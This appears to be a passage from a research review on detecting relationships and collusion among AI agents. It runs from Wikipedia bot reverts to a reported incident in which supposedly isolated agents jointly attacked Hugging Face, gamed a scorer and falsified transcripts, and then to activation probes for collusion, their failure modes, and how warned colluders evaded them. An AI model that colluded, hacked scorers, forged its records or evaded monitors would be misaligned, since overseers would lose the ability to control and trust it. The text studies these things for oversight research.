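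On English Wikipedia, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over a decade, compared with 3 for the average human. Bots edit far more than people do, and Tsvetkova and colleagues noted that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of humans'. But bots were more likely than humans to revert each other in turn, typically about a month apart, and some of these exchanges lasted years. The researchers concluded that bots designed to collaborate could end up in continuous disagreement. They traced most of the disagreement to bots that maintained links between language editions, and suspected that the bots' owners were failing to coordinate.

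Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the study and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Besides counting reverts, they examined individual cases in the context of Wikipedia's rules and discussions. They then classified the reverts by computer, using patterns in the short notes that accompany edits.

The vast majority of the supposed fights were routine, productive work, and some were even collaboration. Geiger and Halfaker accepted that bots sometimes conflict, but conflict on such a scale had not come up in almost a decade of research on how Wikipedia governs its bots. On English Wikipedia, a bot may edit articles only after a committee has approved it for a specific task, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions.

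Their most striking example is Addbot, which removed 146,614 contributions by other bots from English Wikipedia in 20 days in March 2013. The removals came after the period that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, but their method would have counted them as conflict. For years, the other bots had maintained a list in each article of links to the same article in other languages. They had done nothing wrong, but the lists were no longer needed because Wikidata, a shared database, had taken over the job. Addbot's operator had described the task publicly and obtained approval from the English edition and many others.

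The two teams could have agreed about every edit and still chosen different labels, because Geiger and Halfaker found out what each edit was for and who had agreed to it. Without such information, even different kinds of real conflict can look alike. Suppose two bots keep undoing each other's changes to images that lack a proper copyright justification. Their developers may disagree about whether to remove such images, or only about what counts as a proper justification. Or one developer may be angry with the other and have written a bot to undo all of the other's edits. Each dispute needs a different remedy, as with Alice and Bob's newsletter, but all three would appear in the log as reverts.

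Counting reverts was a reasonable choice, because earlier research had compared reverts with Wikipedians' own labels and found that reverts predicted conflict between human editors. But the measure had been checked against ground truth only for people, not for bots. An overseer who borrows a measure from research on people, or on an older kind of agent, would need to test it again.

Geiger and Halfaker could rely on approvals and discussions that people had written for other purposes. The edit notes were also fairly trustworthy, since the operators of approved bots had little reason to disguise routine work. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024) nevertheless repeats the older interpretation, attributing reverts between bots mainly to differences in their guidelines and instructions.

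### The attack on Hugging Face

Relationships are harder to read when agents have something to hide. The attack on Hugging Face, which Rose and colleagues used to compare definitions of collusion, happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

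Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn how the scoring worked.

The investigators found that agents delegated a lot of work. One agent with a large budget took over the notes of an earlier agent that had the same task, and began assigning work to others. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Nine of 30 randomly picked agents had received work that originated with the large-budget agent.

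This coordinator also appointed recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but give the group useful information. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay for two hours. Another urged it to keep its word, arguing that it had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent apparently gave in. Some agents therefore acted against the interests their own tasks gave them, and the group learned things no agent could have found out alone.

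The agents also developed shared norms. They named owners for shared resources, asked one another to hold off, and allowed vetoes. When one owner went silent, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections, and then did the owner's job. The owner later thanked it. Another time, an agent asked for the group's consent to email a researcher and request data. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first dropped the idea.

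These norms did not always work. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone, and many of them acknowledged in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This context shows that they were colluding, although many of these messages would suggest a well-run team if read without it. Context was also needed on Wikipedia, where it showed that apparent fights were routine work. The group was also the kind of unexpected coalition that ARCHES had warned about, though on a far smaller scale.

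The reason the agents followed one another is less clear. According to one researcher, they had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from the group as legitimate instructions. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate this, but they had a model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. The model labelled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as trying to help their peers or the group. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully.

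To reconstruct the relationships, the investigators combined the messages, which were hard to understand on their own, with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and private reasoning. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. In their checks, most estimates were accurate to within a minute. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. In a random sample of 100 messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for six more.

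A model also rated, from 1 to 5, how much an important message had changed what its reader did. This resembles the influence measure of Jaques and colleagues, but uses a model's judgement instead of calculating what the reader would otherwise have done. The agents' words matched their actions much more closely here than in *Colosseum*. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active in the group when the attack took off soon took part.

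The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. These analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. The model that sorted messages by project could not reliably tell two of the main projects apart, so the investigators merged them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

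The agents had also falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found cases that were small tests and easy to spot, but they might have missed subtler ones. The agents' reasoning suggests that they meant to fool the automated scorer and not human investigators, though a false entry misleads both. Geiger and Halfaker could compare the bots' edits with approvals that people had written. Wijk and colleagues knew what OpenAI had told the agents to do, but nearly everything they learned about how the agents treated one another came from records the agents produced themselves.

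## Can a relationship be read from the systems' internal activity?

Agents also leave evidence in their activations, the thousands of intermediate numbers a neural network computes to choose each word or move. Whoever runs the model can record these numbers, and an agent can't simply falsify them the way some of OpenAI's agents wrote false entries in their transcripts.

Activations might help in two situations where behaviour misleads. Agents can act alike without any link between them, like the 18 copies of Claude that chose the same name for a code branch. They can also cooperate without showing it. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, staged 1,000 collusion attempts in simulated committees. In 57 per cent of them, no colluder argued for the secretly favoured option in public before the vote. Most of these silent attempts failed, but an overseer would still want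 to know about them. Mohsin and Rahman also built a classifier that was given every member's public position in every round. When set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of innocent groups, it caught only 5 per cent of the attempts.

Reading a relationship from internal activity requires access to every agent's activations. A company can get this access for its own models, but if the agents come from rival developers, every developer would have to agree to provide it.

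### Cutting a group at its weakest point

Berg and colleagues define a coalition as a subgroup whose members' activations depend more on one another than on everyone else's. They measure dependence by mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. A flip of a fair coin has one bit of uncertainty. If two coins land independently, they have two bits together, and their mutual information is zero. If one always copies the other, they have one bit together, and their mutual information is one bit.

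The method records every agent's activations many times and estimates the mutual information between each pair of agents' activations. It then builds a graph in which each agent is a point and the lines between agents are stronger where the mutual information is higher. Finally, it splits the graph in two where the connections are weakest.

Suppose agents A and B form one team, and C and D form another. The two agents in each team share 0.8 bits of information, and each of the four pairs across teams shares 0.1 bits. The total over all pairs is 2.0 bits, of which 0.4 bits, or 20 per cent, is shared between the teams. On average, a pair within a team shares eight times as much as a pair across teams.

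Choosing the cut that severs the least dependence would often split off a single agent with few links. Berg and colleagues therefore divide the severed dependence separately by the total link strength of the agents on each side, then add the two results. In the example, each agent's links add up to 1.

| Cut | Dependence severed | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B from C and D | 0.4 | 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4 |
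| A from the rest | 1.0 | 1/1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.3 |
| A and C from B and D | 1.8 | 1.8/2 + 1.8/2 = 1.8 |

Checking every cut soon becomes impossible, since 50 agents allow more than 500 trillion. The method finds an approximate answer with linear algebra. If M is the table of mutual information and D is a diagonal matrix of each agent's total, it computes

L = I − D^(−1/2) M D^(−1/2)

and takes the eigenvector that belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue. This gives each agent a number, and the sign of that number decides the agent's side. Here the numbers are proportional to 1, 1, −1 and −1. Repeating the procedure on each side can reveal smaller groups.

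The method produces a cut even if there is no coalition. If every pair shared 0.3 bits, for example, the within-to-across ratio would be 1 and the cut would not indicate a coalition, so an overseer also has to check the ratio.

Berg and colleagues tested the method on twelve agents, each a small network, divided into three groups of four. Each group was made up of two pairs. The agents earned rewards for choosing the same action as their group, and a bonus for matching their partner. In four of five training runs, the first cut kept every group whole, and in the other run it misplaced one agent. Further cuts found all six pairs every time. When two agents swapped groups partway through training, rewards dipped briefly and recovered, but the method found the new groups in all five runs.

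As a control, twelve other agents each learned separately to imitate one of three fixed rules. Agents with the same rule agreed 98 per cent of the time, although they had never exchanged information. Clustering the agents by behaviour grouped them perfectly by rule, scoring 1.00 on an index where chance is about 0. The internal method scored 0.22, and its within-to-across ratio was 1.01. A monitor that relied on behaviour would have wrongly reported three coalitions.

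### A link or a shared input?

Shared signals are a simpler explanation for the successes than coalition. In the game, every member of a group received the same random signal, and each pair shared another. The agents did not see one another's actions or exchange messages. During measurement, each network's activations depended only on its own input, so any mutual information between two networks must have come from the signals they shared. Agents that swapped groups presumably began to receive their new group's signals, which would be enough to change the pattern.

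The control, in which Berg and colleagues gave each agent its own random input during measurement, supports this reading. When they gave all the agents the same input instead, the three groups appeared in the activations too. The experiments therefore show that the method can find agents that share information, but not that it can find agents that influence one another.

Sometimes an overseer is looking for shared information itself, as when two agents hold the same secret message. But two agents that read the same public news page could produce the same pattern. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information can't distinguish interaction from common input, and recommend using the method to choose which groups to inspect more closely.

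Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can't show which agent depends on the other. A coder who depends on a reviewer's approval could look the same as two robots that depend on each other to carry a beam. The method also compares agents in pairs, so it can miss dependence among three agents, as with the three random bits described earlier.

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to a single small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, so this test involved no separate agents. The model read short texts about four named characters, and the researchers compared its activations at the four names. When the text described two teams, the cut matched them in all five repetitions, though the within-to-across ratio was only about 1.09. The cut was inconsistent when the text described a single team.

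In some texts, the stated teams conflicted with who was actually working together. In those cases, the cut always matched the stated teams. It matched the interactions only when the text named no teams. If real agents behaved similarly, an overseer using this method might recover the official team list and miss a coalition between members of different teams.

### Training a detector on known colluders

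HELIOS, a framework from Rose and colleagues, is designed to detect only collusion, which it learns to recognise from examples. It scores each agent with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, then combines the scores into a verdict on the group.

The examples come from their benchmark, NARCBench, in which four agents sit on a committee and choose between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. The benchmark has 50 scenarios from 17 fields. In half the runs, two members have secret instructions to push for the worse option. These two talk privately first, and then all four hold three rounds of public discussion and vote. The probe finds the direction d that best separates colluders' activations from those of honest agents. An agent with activations z gets the score z · d, which is higher the more its activations resemble a colluder's.

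Rose and colleagues tried five ways of judging the group. The simplest takes the highest probe score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which suits a group of four with two colluders. For scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the first gives 3.0 and the second gives 2.5. Another method measures how similar the agents' activations are, without using the probe.

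The results are in AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random collusive group above a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range across four models, using the best method for each.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Committees in fields left out of training | 1.00 |
| Card game with hidden signals between two players | 0.99–1.00 |
| Other work tasks, such as code review and news writing | 0.72–0.93 |

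These figures overstate performance because the best method was picked after the results were known. An overseer would have to choose a method in advance, and on the card game the five methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 for one model, GPT-OSS 20B. A method with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at strict thresholds. On the other work tasks, a method with an AUROC of 0.92 caught only 38 per cent of collusive groups at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With eight agents instead of four, AUROC on these tasks was between 0.42 and 0.74.

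Reading the conversation was sometimes as effective as using the probe. Claude Sonnet 5 identified all 20 collusive card games, with no false alarms, after seeing examples of similar games. When its examples came from the committees, which the probe had learned from, it caught 11. The probe's advantage was therefore greatest when the overseer did not know what form the collusion would take.

All these colluders had instructions to collude. Rose and colleagues also tried their detector on a code-checking game like Cahyono's, in which nobody had told the agents to collude. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.73 across the five methods, and three of them did no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman's probe similarly scored 0.50 on episodes of this kind. A simple classifier based on the words in the messages scored 0.89.

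This is weaker evidence against probes than it seems, because it is unclear whether the agents were deceptive. Rose and colleagues could not say whether the agents had colluded deliberately or judged badly. Cahyono's agents probably weren't protecting each other. If there was no deception in these games, finding none would be the correct result for a probe trained on deceivers.

### Agents that refused

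In NARCBench, every colluder has a secret instruction and no honest agent does. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, whatever the agent decided to do about it.

As precautions, Rose and colleagues varied the wording, gave some honest agents forceful personalities, and kept the secret instruction out of the prompts for the public discussion and the vote. But it was still in the colluders' standing instructions, which the model processes along with each prompt, so it could still affect their activations. The researchers also checked that a probe could not separate two random halves of the honest agents. Neither half had a secret instruction, so this check could not show whether the main probe was detecting one.

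Mohsin and Rahman added cases missing from earlier tests, including agents that were told to collude but refused. These agents received the same instruction as the colluders, plus a note saying they had decided not to follow it, and they then refused in the private channel. A probe trained using Rose and colleagues' method could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). A reconstruction of AcMAS, another published detector, flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers.

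They then trained a new probe with the refusers among the innocent examples. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but it might have been detecting the note. To test this, Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private messages, and had the model process the same public replies again. The AUROC fell to 0.61. In three repetitions with other models or another task, it fell to between 0.75 and 0.80. When they used this probe as a live alarm, it usually went off in the round when the instruction arrived.

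The drop may be partly because the probe was not trained on such shortened inputs. Mohsin and Rahman therefore trained another probe on agents that all had the same instruction and could choose whether to follow it. Agents that followed it and agents that refused had identical prompts, so this probe could not use the instruction to tell them apart. It scored 0.73 after the removal, so the activations do contain some information about the agent's decision.

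In a further test, researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and did not mention collusion in any prompt. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model on honest agents' replies.

| What the probe had to separate | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders from refusers | 1.00 | 0.93 |
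| The same, with the instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents with a trained-in goal from agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The 0.995 result shows that the probe trained with refusers responds to more than instructions. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that it detects an active goal that the agent hasn't rejected, wherever the goal came from. In support of this, erasing the probe's direction from colluders' activations cut their success rate from 41 to 26 per cent, while erasing a random direction did not cause a similar drop. But the probe might also be responding to a trace of the colluders' style that the training left behind.

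The probe is also less useful to an overseer than the figure suggests. At a threshold meant to give a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, it flagged every group with the trained-in goal, but also 21 per cent of the groups trained on honest replies and 28 per cent of the groups with no extra training. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms here, but caught only 14 per cent of the groups with the goal.

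Timing is another problem, because after a vote, a rule that flags any group in which somebody voted for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.990 without using activations. The same rule can't detect any collusion before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues are inconsistent about this, describing the activations as taken from the discussion in one appendix and from the final vote in another.

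The latest version of that paper doesn't cite Mohsin and Rahman or test agents that refuse. It discards runs in which the instructed agents didn't both vote as told or showed no sign of coordinating, which leaves 36 of the 50 collusive runs. Some of the discarded runs could have served as the missing control. The closest it comes to a reply is the code-checking game, which the researchers included partly to control for the effect of instructions.

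### How often would an alarm be right?

The best version of the probe trained on free choices caught 45 per cent of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Suppose an overseer monitors 100,000 conversations, of which one in a thousand is collusive. The probe would catch 45 of the 100 collusive conversations. It would also flag 1 per cent of the 99,900 innocent ones, which is 999. The share of alarms that are right is

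45 / (45 + 999) ≈ 4 per cent

The probe's AUROC of 0.91 does not indicate this result. A stricter threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, would make about 19 per cent of alarms correct, but the probe would miss 76 of the 100 collusive conversations. The share of correct alarms also depends heavily on how common collusion is. If one conversation in ten were collusive, about 83 per cent of alarms would be correct at the original threshold.

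A detector could still be useful for screening if only 4 per cent of its alarms were correct. An overseer who investigated every alarm would find about one collusive conversation in 23, compared with one in a thousand when picking conversations at random.

But the false-alarm rate may not stay at 1 per cent. When Mohsin and Rahman moved the probe trained with refusers from committees to code review, the rate rose to 2.5 per cent, and moving from code review to committees raised it to 4 per cent. Agents may also adapt. Telling them about the monitor reduced the share of attempts it caught from 87 to 71 per cent, and telling colluders to evade it reduced the share to 55 per cent, although resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

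The probe trained on free choices was most likely to raise false alarms about agents that were coordinating honestly in private. An overseer would have to examine what these agents said and did to distinguish them from colluders.
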